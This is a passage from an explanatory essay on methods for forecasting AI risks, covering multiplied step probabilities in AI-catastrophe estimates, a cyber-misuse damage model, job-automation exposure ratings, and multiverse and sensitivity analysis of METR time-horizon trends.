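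Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the two experts start with equal weight, the chance of the first step is 0.6. After that step happens, the worried expert's weight rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, which makes the chance of the second step 0.75. The third step has a chance of 0.84, and by the sixth the chance is about 0.9. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 26.6%. Using 0.6 for every step ignores the evidence each step would provide about which expert is right.

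### Putting distributions on Carlsmith's steps

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* examines what happens when every step has a range of answers instead of a single number. Bates, a health economist, wrote the essay in 2022 for a contest that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, held to test its own estimates. The fund put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence is built, and said an estimate as low as 3% would greatly change its plans.

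The numbers came from a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The steps differed slightly from Carlsmith's in that they were conditional on AGI being invented, had no deadline, and excluded cases in which someone deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic.

The average answers for the individual steps ranged from 57.0% to 97.2%, and their product was 18.7%. The average direct estimate of the overall chance was 23.2%. For the experts, the product was 29.6% and the average direct estimate was 39.1%. The groups differed most on whether the AI's power would grow until it disempowers humanity, with an average of 57.0% among all respondents and 75.9% among the experts. Bates attributes almost all of the gap between the groups to this step. But substituting the experts' figure for this step alone raises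 the product only from 18.7% to 24.9%, so the smaller differences matter too.

Bates then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to explain why people see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds across all the results was 1.6%.

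Many of the results are low because the probabilities are multiplied, so a high estimate at one step cannot make up for a low estimate at another. Four estimates of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth estimate of 100% would not raise that. Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and that most experts overestimate it almost tenfold.

That conclusion depends on which average the analyst takes and when. All the results in this table come from the same survey.

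| Procedure | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Recombine answers at random, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

With the arithmetic mean, recombining the answers at random changes almost nothing, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. Uncertainty about the steps therefore does not lower the expected probability. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% happens because probabilities near 0% or 100% strongly affect the geometric mean of odds. Most answers for each step are high, and the near-certain ones raise that step's average, but most of the multiplied probabilities are small, and the tiny ones lower the final average.

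For expected harm, which is probability times damage, the arithmetic mean is the right choice. If an insurer held many policies like the two-expert example, half with a 53.1% chance of a claim and half with almost none, it would pay out on about 27% of them. Premiums based on a 2.8% chance would be far too low to cover those claims.

Bates concedes that the fair betting odds may not be 1.6%, and considers the whole distribution more useful than any average. Bates argues that planners should prepare separately for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and that research into which one we live in could save trillions of dollars. This is good advice if the spread of answers reflects something research could discover, but a survey that asks for single numbers cannot show whether it does. People may answer 50% because they think the outcome depends on chance events nobody can foresee, or because they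 think controlling AI is either very easy or very hard and nobody yet knows which. More research would help much only in the second case.

Random recombination also breaks the links between one person's answers. Keeping each respondent's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, from 9.65% to 17.3%. Bates lists this sensitivity as a main weakness and calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

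The estimate also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. Leaving out the most extreme answers to each step raises it from 1.6% to roughly 7%. Bates had already replaced answers of 0% with 1% and 100% with 99%, because the odds cannot be calculated otherwise, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

Bates tested the skew towards low risks in several ways, and it persisted. With only the experts' answers, or with adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35–40% of the results were below 3%, compared with half in the main analysis. Merging the six steps into four made very low risks less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. All of these tests assumed that only one AGI is ever built. If there were five, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance would be 23%.

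An expected probability of 10–17% therefore summarizes this survey better than 1.6%, but it still reflects only the beliefs of 42 volunteers, most of whom were probably more concerned about AI than the average person.

### From benchmark scores to cyber damage

Forecasters of cybercrime have an advantage, because they can start from harm that already happens. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this to estimate how much AI adds to the damage. Murray and several of the co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk management. The team objects that AI developers usually set safeguards according to capability thresholds, which don't measure risk and so cannot show how much a safeguard reduces it. Their own calculation gives an amount of money:

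expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

It has six steps.

1. Choose representative scenarios. Four cybersecurity experts helped select nine, including a ransomware attack and an attack to disrupt infrastructure.
2. Divide each attack into stages, such as getting into the network and running malicious code. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and each has its own chance of success.
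3. Estimate the four factors for attackers who use little or no AI, from threat reports and past cases. An expert checked the numbers for each scenario.
4. Choose measurements of AI capability that can stand in for its usefulness to attackers. The team used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had AI that reached a given score.
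6. Fit a probability distribution to each estimate and its confidence interval, then combine them by Monte Carlo simulation.

Step five relies entirely on expert judgement to turn benchmark scores into probabilities. No data show how much more often a phishing campaign succeeds when the attacker's AI can solve a particular Cybench task. But once the experts have given their estimates, anyone can enter a new AI model's score and get a new damage estimate without asking them again. The mapping stops at a perfect score, so it gives the same probabilities for any two AI models that solve every task.

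Moderate increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten groups each make five attempts a year, with a 4% chance of success per attempt and $2 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $4 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 12, the attempts per group to eight, the chance of success to 6% and the damage per success to $2.5 million, the expected damage rises to $14.4 million a year, even though no factor grows by more than 60%.

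For one of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. AI can multiply a 40% chance of success by 2.5 at most, but it could multiply the number of attempts by a hundred. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks.

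The team also used language models to simulate experts, which makes it feasible to estimate hundreds of numbers, and a human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they often predicted that AI would have a much smaller effect on quantities. This made their estimates of total risk lower, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. The choice between human and simulated experts therefore matters most for very capable AI, which forecasts are usually about. Nobody yet knows which group is more accurate.

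The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty, which can lower expected damage even if the central estimates are identical. Suppose two experts agree on the median number of attempts, but one gives a 90% interval from a third of the median to three times it, and the other gives an interval from a tenth to ten times. If the analyst fits a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards high values, the mean is 1.25 times the median for the confident expert and 2.7 times for the less confident one. The human experts in the study varied a lot in how confident they were about their own uncertainty, so any damage estimate depends partly on the experts' temperament.

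The team runs the simulation separately for each expert and then pools the results. This keeps each expert's answers together, as in the calculation that gave 26.6% for the two experts, and avoids the main problem with random recombination.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the estimated damage, and AI that could solve every benchmark task increased it significantly more. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They published the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when a risk is described only as "high" or "moderate".

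### Training a classifier on labelled jobs

Forecasts of job losses have relied more on labelled examples. The most famous is a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, which long predates today's language models. They started from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. With other machine-learning researchers, they hand-labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not. They then trained a classifier on these labels and used it to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations was automatable.

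They used a Gaussian process classifier, which assumes that similar occupations have similar chances of being automatable. Each occupation has a list of characteristics x and a hidden score f(x), and its probability is σ(f(x)), with the same σ as in METR's success curve. In a common version, the assumed correlation between the scores of two occupations is

exp(−distance² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where the distance measures how much their characteristics differ and ℓ sets how far the influence of a label extends. An occupation that closely resembles several automatable ones gets a high probability. One that resembles no labelled occupation stays near the classifier's starting assumption, which is usually 50%.

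Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%. Such occupations accounted for 47% of US employment. The labels used to estimate these probabilities covered whether machines could technically do the job, but not whether employers would want them to. Many people nonetheless took the 47% figure as a forecast of job losses.

With only 70 labels, each one affected the result for many other occupations, and more computation could not correct a mistake shared by the people who supplied the labels. The results also depended on the nine characteristics Frey and Osborne used, such as originality, negotiation and manual dexterity, which they considered obstacles to automation. The classifier could rate an occupation as safe only if it scored highly on something that researchers in 2013 thought machines would struggle with.

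In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged the 47% figure in a study for the OECD. Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and calculated a separate probability for each worker. Only 9% of US workers were above the 70% threshold.

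The threshold explains how the results can differ so much. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a 75% probability of automation. If they all do the same work, all 100 are at high risk. But if 40 of them do routine work with a probability of 90%, and the other 60 also deal with customers and have a probability of 65%, the average is still 75% but only 40 workers are at high risk. The fall from 47% to 9% therefore does not necessarily mean that Arntz and colleagues expected a fifth as much automation.

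Looking at individual workers is more realistic, since people with the same job title often do different things. But the estimate by Arntz and colleagues still depended on the original 70 labels, because it started from probabilities produced by the classifier trained on those labels.

### How the rater changes the score

Researchers now often have language models rate every task in O*NET, so they no longer need to extend a few labels to hundreds of occupations. Many use a scheme based on one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who defined four classes of exposure to AI. Tasks in E0 are not exposed. A task belongs to E1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and to E2 or E3 if the model would also need additional software or other capabilities to do so. Exposure in this sense is broader than automation because it includes tasks that AI would help people do.

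The choice of rater can greatly change the size of these classes. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares seven language models on 16,956 tasks. The models put between 12% and 24% of the tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 41% in the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They put more tasks in E0 and about as many or more in E1.

An occupation's score then depends on how much the E2 and E3 tasks count:

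exposure = share of tasks in E1 + δ × share in E2 or E3

The weight δ is a judgement about how soon the additional software will be in use. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 20.5 percentage points to the average task's exposure with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, but only 6 to 12 points with the ratings by the seven language models. The more tasks a rater puts in E2 and E3, the more sensitive the forecast is to δ.

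Rankings of occupations seem more stable than the scores. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three language models rated how well AI could learn each of nearly 18,000 tasks in 894 occupations through reinforcement learning. The models ruled out similar shares of tasks as too physical, but GLM-5.3's scores for the remaining tasks averaged 59.6, compared with 52.0 and 52.1 for the other two. The scores' broad relationship with older measures of exposure was the same for all three models.

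A difference of 7.5 points could still change a headline figure considerably. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and tasks scoring above 60 counted as highly exposed, 49% of the feasible tasks would qualify under GLM-5.3's ratings and 30% under the other two. The 70% threshold in the older studies has the same problem. Any of the three sets of ratings is probably reliable enough for deciding which occupations to watch, but anyone counting the jobs at risk should report the count under each set.

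*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of British jobs, keeps more of the disagreement between raters. It had commercial language models rate 44 tasks separately in each of 25 occupation groups, so the same task can be more exposed in one kind of job than in another. The models gave a probability for each of the four classes instead of choosing one. A task that is a close call between E0 and E1 can therefore count as half exposed, rather than fully exposed or not exposed at all. The study also counts a task as exposed if AI saves 25% of a typical worker's time, half the saving that Eloundou and colleagues require. A task on which AI saves 30% is therefore exposed only under the study's definition, even if the raters agree completely about what AI can do.

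Changing the data behind the ratings can matter more than changing the language model. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compares language models' exposure ratings with a measure based on what people use AI for. The usage measure scores each task by how closely its wording resembles the nearest of 680 tasks for which people have used Claude. The correlation between the two measures is 0.284 for individual tasks and 0.386 for whole job vacancies, so they share only about 8% and 15% of their variation. The tenth of tasks most similar to actual use had exposure ratings 44% higher than the least similar tenth, but the correlations are too weak for a forecaster to substitute one measure for the other.

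Recorded use is also a biased source of labels, though it may look more objective. *Who Counts as Exposed?* tested weighting its raters by how well they matched a target in which 92% of the values were zero. The most conservative language model matched best, as expected, because a rater that called every task unexposed would be right 92% of the time. A forecast trained on such labels treats tasks that nobody uses AI for today as tasks that AI will not affect, which is a poor assumption while capabilities are growing quickly.

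A language model can also give different ratings when it repeats the same task. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) check agreement between language models and between repeated runs, and compare their scores with actual adoption of AI. They publish their prompts and settings so that others can redo the ratings with a newer model.

Even with a perfect exposure score, a forecaster estimating job losses would still have to judge whether employers will adopt the AI, whether demand for the work will grow as it gets cheaper, and how many of the affected workers will find other jobs. Each judgement requires a probability that depends on the earlier ones, so the errors compound as they do in Carlsmith's argument.

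## Varying the choices systematically

The effect of one modelling choice on a forecast can depend on the others. For example, slower growth causes a longer delay when the threshold is farther away, so assuming both slower growth and a farther threshold shifts the date by more than the sum of their separate effects. Multiverse analysis accounts for these interactions by running the forecast under every defensible combination of choices and showing all the results.

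### The procedure

The first four of these steps follow *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which was written for social scientists. The last two steps make the results usable.

1. List every choice that could change the date, including the core model.
2. Write down the defensible options for each choice and the reason for each option, before seeing any results.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense.
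4. Run all the remaining specifications, or a random sample if there are too many, and record any that fail.
5. Show every result together with the choices that produced it.
6. Find out which choices account for the spread.

Earlier forecasts, published criticism and other analysts are good sources of options. An option doesn't belong in the grid if nobody would defend it as their own main analysis.

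Modelling choices that are sensible individually can be invalid in combination. The nanosecond test of the AI 2027 simulation combined a tiny starting horizon with a doubling time estimated for a much longer horizon. Other combinations fail when run. For example, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have no measurable horizon without METR's very short tasks. If a forecaster drops such a run without reporting it, readers will not learn that the specification cannot use the early data.

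Linde and colleagues tried the procedure on a published study of how much news outlets in different countries report on China. Six decisions, such as which keywords count as a mention of China, produced 144 specifications. All the estimates were in the same direction as the original, but some of their uncertainty intervals included zero. For resource-intensive analyses, they recommend a smaller grid of the most important choices. Because selecting those choices could favour a preferred result, they advise registering the list in advance.

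### Twelve specifications of one forecast

The wait until an AI model reaches a given time horizon depends on three choices in the simplest exponential forecast:

- the doubling time, which is 88.6, 130.8 or 196.5 days depending on whether the trend starts in 2024, 2023 or 2019;
- the starting horizon, which is either the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 or half of that, because a different set of tasks can easily change a horizon by a factor of two;
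- the threshold, which is 167 hours (a month of work) or 2,000 hours (about a year).

Combining three options for one choice with two options for each of the other two gives 12 specifications. All 12 are valid only if the lower starting horizon reflects a correction that halves every AI model's horizon. If METR had overestimated only the newest models, correcting the error would also flatten the recent trend, and a starting horizon of 160 minutes would no longer be consistent with a doubling time of 88.6 days.

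Each wait is the doubling time multiplied by log2(threshold ÷ starting horizon). A horizon of 320 minutes must double 4.97 times to reach 167 hours and 8.55 times to reach 2,000 hours. Starting from 160 minutes adds one doubling to each. The table gives the waits in days.

| Doubling time | 320 minutes to 167 hours | 160 minutes to 167 hours | 320 minutes to 2,000 hours | 160 minutes to 2,000 hours | Average |
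|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 440 | 529 | 758 | 846 | 643 |
| 130.8 days | 650 | 781 | 1,118 | 1,249 | 950 |
| 196.5 days | 976 | 1,173 | 1,680 | 1,877 | 1,427 |

Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the dates run from February 2027 to January 2031.

### Changing one choice at a time

The easiest way to test a forecast is to change one choice at a time, returning to the baseline before each change. With a baseline doubling time of 130.8 days, starting horizon of 320 minutes and threshold of 167 hours, the wait is 650 days. The other two doubling times give 440 and 976 days, the lower starting horizon gives 781, and the higher threshold gives 1,118. A forecaster who stopped after these five runs would report a range of 440 to 1,118 days and miss the dates, up to two years later, that result from changing several choices at once.

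Changing all three choices together lengthens the wait by more than the sum of their separate delays. The slow doubling time adds 326 days, the lower starting horizon 131 and the higher threshold 469. Adding these delays gives a total wait of 1,576 days, but changing all three together gives 1,877. The extra 301 days come from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. The lower start and the higher threshold together add about 4.6 doublings, and each of those takes 65.7 days longer at the slow pace.

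Interactions can be much larger than this. In the AI 2027 simulation, changing the required horizon had more than three times as much effect under exponential growth as under superexponential growth. A forecaster who tested the required horizon only under superexponential growth would have concluded that it had little effect.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to explain the weakness of changing one input at a time. If three inputs vary over ranges of equal length, their possible combinations form a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which takes up about half of its volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere takes up only 0.25% of the space, and the rest goes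 untested.

The unexplored volume doesn't matter if effects simply add up, because the analyst can then calculate the results at the corners from the separate effects. Saltelli and colleagues accept that the method is adequate in that case. But most forecasts of AI risk multiply or compound their inputs, so forecasters cannot assume that effects add up.

Changing one factor at a time is still very common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% of the sensitivity analyses used this method. In 57 papers, it was clearly used on calculations where effects do not simply add up, which makes the analysis faulty. The share of faulty papers depends on how the reviewers treat the papers that were too unclear to judge: 20% if they count as sound, 37% if they are left out, and 65% if they count as faulty. Even 20%, the safest figure, is a lot for papers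 that others cite as examples.

More recently, *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers on valuing flexible investments. Of these, 66% changed one input at a time, and only four used a method that varies all inputs together. Neither review covered AI forecasts, but nothing suggests that AI forecasters do better.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why analysts change one input at a time. When only one input has changed, the analyst knows what caused the new result. Simulations are also more likely to crash when many inputs change together, and honestly combining all the uncertainties may give a range too wide to satisfy whoever asked for the forecast.

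Changing one choice at a time is still useful for finding bugs and explaining a forecast. Changing two at a time catches interactions between pairs, and would have been enough to explain the missing 301 days. Ten choices make 45 pairs, and if each choice has three options, testing every combination takes 59,049 runs, compared with 21 for single changes. That takes little computing time if each run is a simple formula, but may take too much if each run requires refitting METR's data thousands of times.

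### Dividing up the variance

With the full grid available, a forecaster can calculate how much of the spread each choice explains. The first-order index of a choice is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here Y is the forecast result, X_i is the choice, and E[Y | X_i] is the average result for a given option, taken over all the other choices. If the averages for the different options are far apart, the choice explains much of the variation in the forecast.

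In the 12-specification grid, the averages for the three doubling times are 643, 950 and 1,427 days, and the variance of these three numbers is about 103,900. The variance of all 12 results is about 177,200. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of 59% for the doubling time. The same calculation gives 35% for the threshold, whose averages are 758 and 1,255 days, and 3% for the starting horizon, whose averages are 937 and 1,076. The remaining 4% comes from interactions. (The rounded shares add up to 101%.)

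The total index adds all the interactions that involve the choice:

T_i = E[Var(Y | all choices except X_i)] ÷ Var(Y)

The total index for the doubling time comes from averaging the variance within each of the table's four columns of waits, where only the doubling time changes. The total indices are 62% for the doubling time, 38% for the threshold and 3% for the starting horizon. They add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every choice involved.

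The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned which option was right, so it shows where better information would help most. Here, research on the growth rate would help more than measuring the newest AI model more precisely. The forecaster can safely ignore a choice whose total index is close to zero, because fixing it at any of its options will hardly affect the result.

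A choice with a low first-order index can still affect the forecast. Some alternatives to METR's success curve lower an AI model's 50% horizon and raise its 80% horizon. Suppose switching curves delays a forecast based on the 50% horizon by 80 days and brings forward a forecast based on the 80% horizon by 80 days. The average effect is zero, and so is the first-order index, but the choice of curve matters in both cases. Only the total index would reveal this. However, as *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) points out, the two indices together do not identify which other choice is involved, so the forecaster has to examine pairs of choices.

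A share of variance can also sound larger than it is, because variance is measured in squared days. Learning the doubling time would remove 59% of the variance but reduce the standard deviation by only 36%, from 421 days to about 271. The remaining standard deviation would also depend on the value learned. It would be 165 days for a doubling time of 88.6 days and 365 days for a doubling time of 196.5 days.

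### How the shares depend on the options

All these percentages describe the grid, so they change when its options change.

| Change to the grid | Doubling time | Threshold | Starting horizon | Interactions | Range in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 35% | 3% | 4% | 440–1,877 |
| Drop 88.6 days | 37% | 56% | 4% | 2% | 650–1,877 |
| Drop 130.8 days | 66% | 28% | 2% | 4% | 440–1,877 |
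| Drop 196.5 days | 35% | 58% | 5% | 2% | 440–1,249 |
| Drop 160 minutes | 57% | 39% | none | 4% | 440–1,680 |
| Drop 2,000 hours | 92% | none | 7% | 1% | 440–1,173 |
| Add 640 minutes | 52% | 36% | 7% | 4% | 352–1,877 |

Dropping either the fastest or the slowest doubling time makes the threshold the most important choice. Someone could reasonably drop the slowest, because the horizons METR measured in early 2026 were well above that trend. The last row adds a starting horizon of 640 minutes, because the original grid allowed for METR's measurement being too high but not too low. This addition more than doubles the starting horizon's share, though the share remains small.

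The shares also depend on the question. Suppose a planner only wants to know whether the threshold will be reached within three years. The answer is yes in seven of the 12 specifications. If yes is scored as 1 and no as 0, the doubling time explains 40% of the variance, the threshold 26%, the starting horizon 3% and interactions 31%. Interactions matter far more here because one choice often changes the answer only for certain values of the others. For example, the answer is always yes at the fastest doubling time, whatever the threshold and starting horizon.

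### Monte Carlo with many inputs

A grid works well for choices with a few distinct options. For inputs that can take any value in a range, such as a doubling time between 2.5 and 9 months, forecasters usually use Monte Carlo simulation. It varies all the inputs together, so the resulting range of dates reflects interactions that changing one input at a time would miss.

A histogram of dates shows only how uncertain the forecast is. Saltelli and colleagues call measuring this uncertainty "uncertainty analysis" and distinguish it from sensitivity analysis, which traces the uncertainty to its sources. Kozlova and Yeomans likewise count a Monte Carlo simulation as a sensitivity analysis only if the analyst examines how the results relate to the inputs.

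That follow-up is often easy. The forecaster saves each run's inputs and the date it produces, sorts the runs by one input and divides them into, say, 20 equal groups. The variance of the groups' average dates, divided by the variance of all the dates, is roughly the first-order index of that input. No new runs are needed if each group has enough for its average to be stable. Anyone could do this with the AI 2027 simulation, because its code is public.

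If a few runs put the arrival in the 2100s, they can account for most of the variance, and the indices will mainly reflect whatever makes those runs so late. A planner who cares about the next five years would learn little from such indices. One remedy is to analyse the logarithm of the wait. Another is Monte Carlo filtering, which divides the runs into those that reach the threshold by a given date and those that do not, then compares the inputs in the two groups. An input whose values look the same in both groups probably has little influence on its own.

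In the 12-specification grid, for example, three specifications reach their threshold within two years. All three set that threshold at 167 hours, and two of them use the fastest doubling time. For that planner, the definition of a dangerous capability matters at least as much as the growth rate.

Monte Carlo simulation also requires a probability for every value of every input. Assigning probabilities to doubling times is a judgement about the world, but assigning them to thresholds makes little sense, because the threshold depends on which harm someone is worried about. Forecasters should therefore run the simulation separately for each threshold. The usual formulas also assume that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful when the forecaster estimated the starting level and the growth rate from the same data.

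### Showing all the results

A specification curve is a chart that arranges the results from smallest to largest and marks below each one which options produced it. A reader can see, for instance, whether the earliest dates all come from the same doubling time. The chart is easy to read with 12 specifications but difficult with more than a hundred.

The best-known example comes from the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn and his colleagues, who reanalysed a 2014 study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The claim depended on choices such as whether to leave out the deadliest storms. Their grid had 1,728 specifications, too many for one chart, so they plotted the 50 most extreme results and 200 chosen at random.

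A density plot stays readable at any size, but it shows only how often each result occurs, not the choices behind it. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, propose a tree instead. A program splits the results into two groups using the choice that makes each group as uniform as possible, splits each group again, and then removes the splits that explain little.

Applied to the 12 specifications, this method first separates the slowest doubling time from the other two, then splits both groups by threshold:

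| Doubling time | Threshold | Waits in days |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 or 130.8 days | 167 hours | 440–781 |
| 88.6 or 130.8 days | 2,000 hours | 758–1,249 |
| 196.5 days | 167 hours | 976–1,173 |
| 196.5 days | 2,000 hours | 1,680–1,877 |

These four groups account for 88% of the variance. Unlike the indices, they also show that waits of more than 1,250 days occur only when the slowest trend is combined with the higher threshold.

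Each result also has its own statistical uncertainty. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives waits of 532 to 800 days for the baseline specification. A specification curve can show such an interval around every point. Judging whether two results really differ is harder, because specifications usually share most of their data and therefore most of their random error. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, notes that researchers have no standard procedure for measuring what they learn from such comparisons, and proposes one for regressions that accounts for the shared error.

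### Grids that are too wide

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that it can make a result look far less certain than it is. The social scientists Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications on questions in political science and concluded that many findings were fragile. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed their study in a letter to the journal PNAS. According to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), an announcement from her own department, she argued that including unjustified specifications can vastly overstate uncertainty and that a few thoughtful ones are a better test.

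A grid of AI forecasts could be padded in the same way, for example with the HCAST contributor's first rerun of METR's analysis, which the contributor later corrected. If the grid included the uncorrected version, its latest date would be years later because of a known mistake.

In *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas answer that experts often disagree about what is justified, so narrowing the grid first can exclude the disagreement that the analysis should examine. They also say the purpose is to learn which choices matter. In their four cases, changing the outcome measure or the sample shifted the results far more than changing the control variables did. They add that even among the specifications Auspurg accepted, over 65% of the estimates were statistically insignificant.

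That last point is weaker than it sounds, since an estimate can be insignificant because the sample is small, without contradicting the others. The argument about purpose is stronger, because an analyst can learn from a wide grid that one assumption moves the date by years, and then examine that assumption closely. But the full range of dates in the grid still shouldn't be treated as a measure of uncertainty, which calls for Auspurg's stricter standard.

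A grid also gives too wide a range of results when it mixes different questions. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that there is no reason to expect different research questions to have the same answer. The 12-specification grid mixes two events, reaching a month-long horizon and reaching a year-long one, so the 35% of the variance due to the threshold is not uncertainty about when either will happen. Separate grids give 440 to 1,173 days for the month and 758 to 1,877 days for the year. In each, the doubling time explains more than 90% of the variance.

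The share of specifications that reach their threshold within three years depends on which specifications the analyst includes, so reading it as a probability is another common mistake. Here the share is seven out of 12, or 58%. If an analyst added doubling times of 85 and 92 days, from slightly different versions of the trend since 2024, all eight new specifications would reach their threshold within three years. The share would rise to 15 out of 20, or 75%, without any new information about AI.

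Rohrer and colleagues discuss an alternative reading, which treats every result as possible, however few specifications produce it. This is sensible if every specification is justified, but a single bad specification can set one end of the range. To get a probability, a forecaster has to give each specification a weight and defend it.

Summary statistics can lead to the same mistake. *Stress contagion in school*, a study with 9,240 specifications, describes a "robustness ratio", which divides the average estimate by the combined spread from sampling and from the choice of specification. A ratio above 2 is supposed to indicate a robust result. The 12 forecasts have an average of 1,006 days and a standard deviation of 421, which gives a ratio of 2.4 if sampling error is ignored. They would count as robust even though the earliest and latest dates are almost four years apart. The ratio tests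 whether an effect differs from zero, which is already known for a waiting time.

Running a large grid of analyses does not by itself settle a dispute either. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers' digital technology use and well-being. One team found that any association was small. The other disagreed with some of the first team's analysis choices and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and well-being.

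### Grids that are too narrow

A grid can also fail to vary the assumption that people doubt most. All 12 specifications assume exponential growth, so their range does not reflect uncertainty about the shape of the trend. METR's 2025 sensitivity analysis had the same limitation, and more runs would have made its interval more precise but still left out that uncertainty.

Adding a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last produces 24 specifications. The earliest wait falls from 440 days to 361, and the latest stays at 1,877. With equal weights, the doubling time explains 54% of the variance, the threshold 24%, the shape of growth 13%, interactions 7% and the starting horizon 2%. The forecast is therefore fairly sensitive to the shape of growth, which the first grid did not vary.

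An S-curve that levels off below a one-month horizon gives no date, so the variance of the waits is undefined. Leaving out the runs that never reach the threshold would bias the forecast towards early dates. We can still ask whether each run reaches its threshold within three years. If the grid consists of the 12 exponential specifications and 12 matching ones with such a ceiling, seven of the 24 do. The shape of growth now explains 41% of the variance in the yes-or-no answer, compared with 12% for the doubling time and 8% for the threshold.

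Those shares depend on giving the S-curve half the weight, which is more than the recent measurements seem to justify. Its share would shrink with less weight. But leaving the S-curve out gives it a weight of zero, and readers cannot tell from the range of dates that it was omitted. When there are too many choices to test them all, the first ones to include are those that informed critics dispute, even if the forecaster expects them to make little difference.

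## Testing a forecast against outcomes and other analysts

A grid of specifications contains only the choices its author thought of, so all of its results can be wrong in the same direction. Comparing the forecast with what happened, or giving the same data to analysts who have not seen the author's method, can reveal such an error.

### How a backtest works

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past:

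1. Choose a past date.
2. Fit the forecasting model only to data that existed by then.
3. Project forward and compare the projection with later measurements.
4. Move the date forward and repeat.

In April 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was o3's 110 minutes, and its long-run trend had a doubling time of 207 days. Extending that trend by 300 days, to February 2026, gives a horizon of about 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The projection was too low by a factor of 2.4, or 1.26 doublings, so the trend would have reached 12 hours about 260 days late. But METR changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. If the change would have raised o3's horizon by the same percentage, it accounts for half of that delay.

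### Six methods compared

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used backtests to choose between six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They sorted 38 AI models by release date into four roughly equal groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

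Two of the methods go straight from an AI model's release date or training compute (the computing power that went into training it) to its score. The other four predict a general measure of ability first:

ability = c × input + d

benchmark score = σ(e × ability + f)

The input is the release date or the logarithm of training compute. Ability is either a combined score from other benchmarks or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two AI answers. The table gives the typical error for leading AI models, in percentage points.

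| Measure of ability | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

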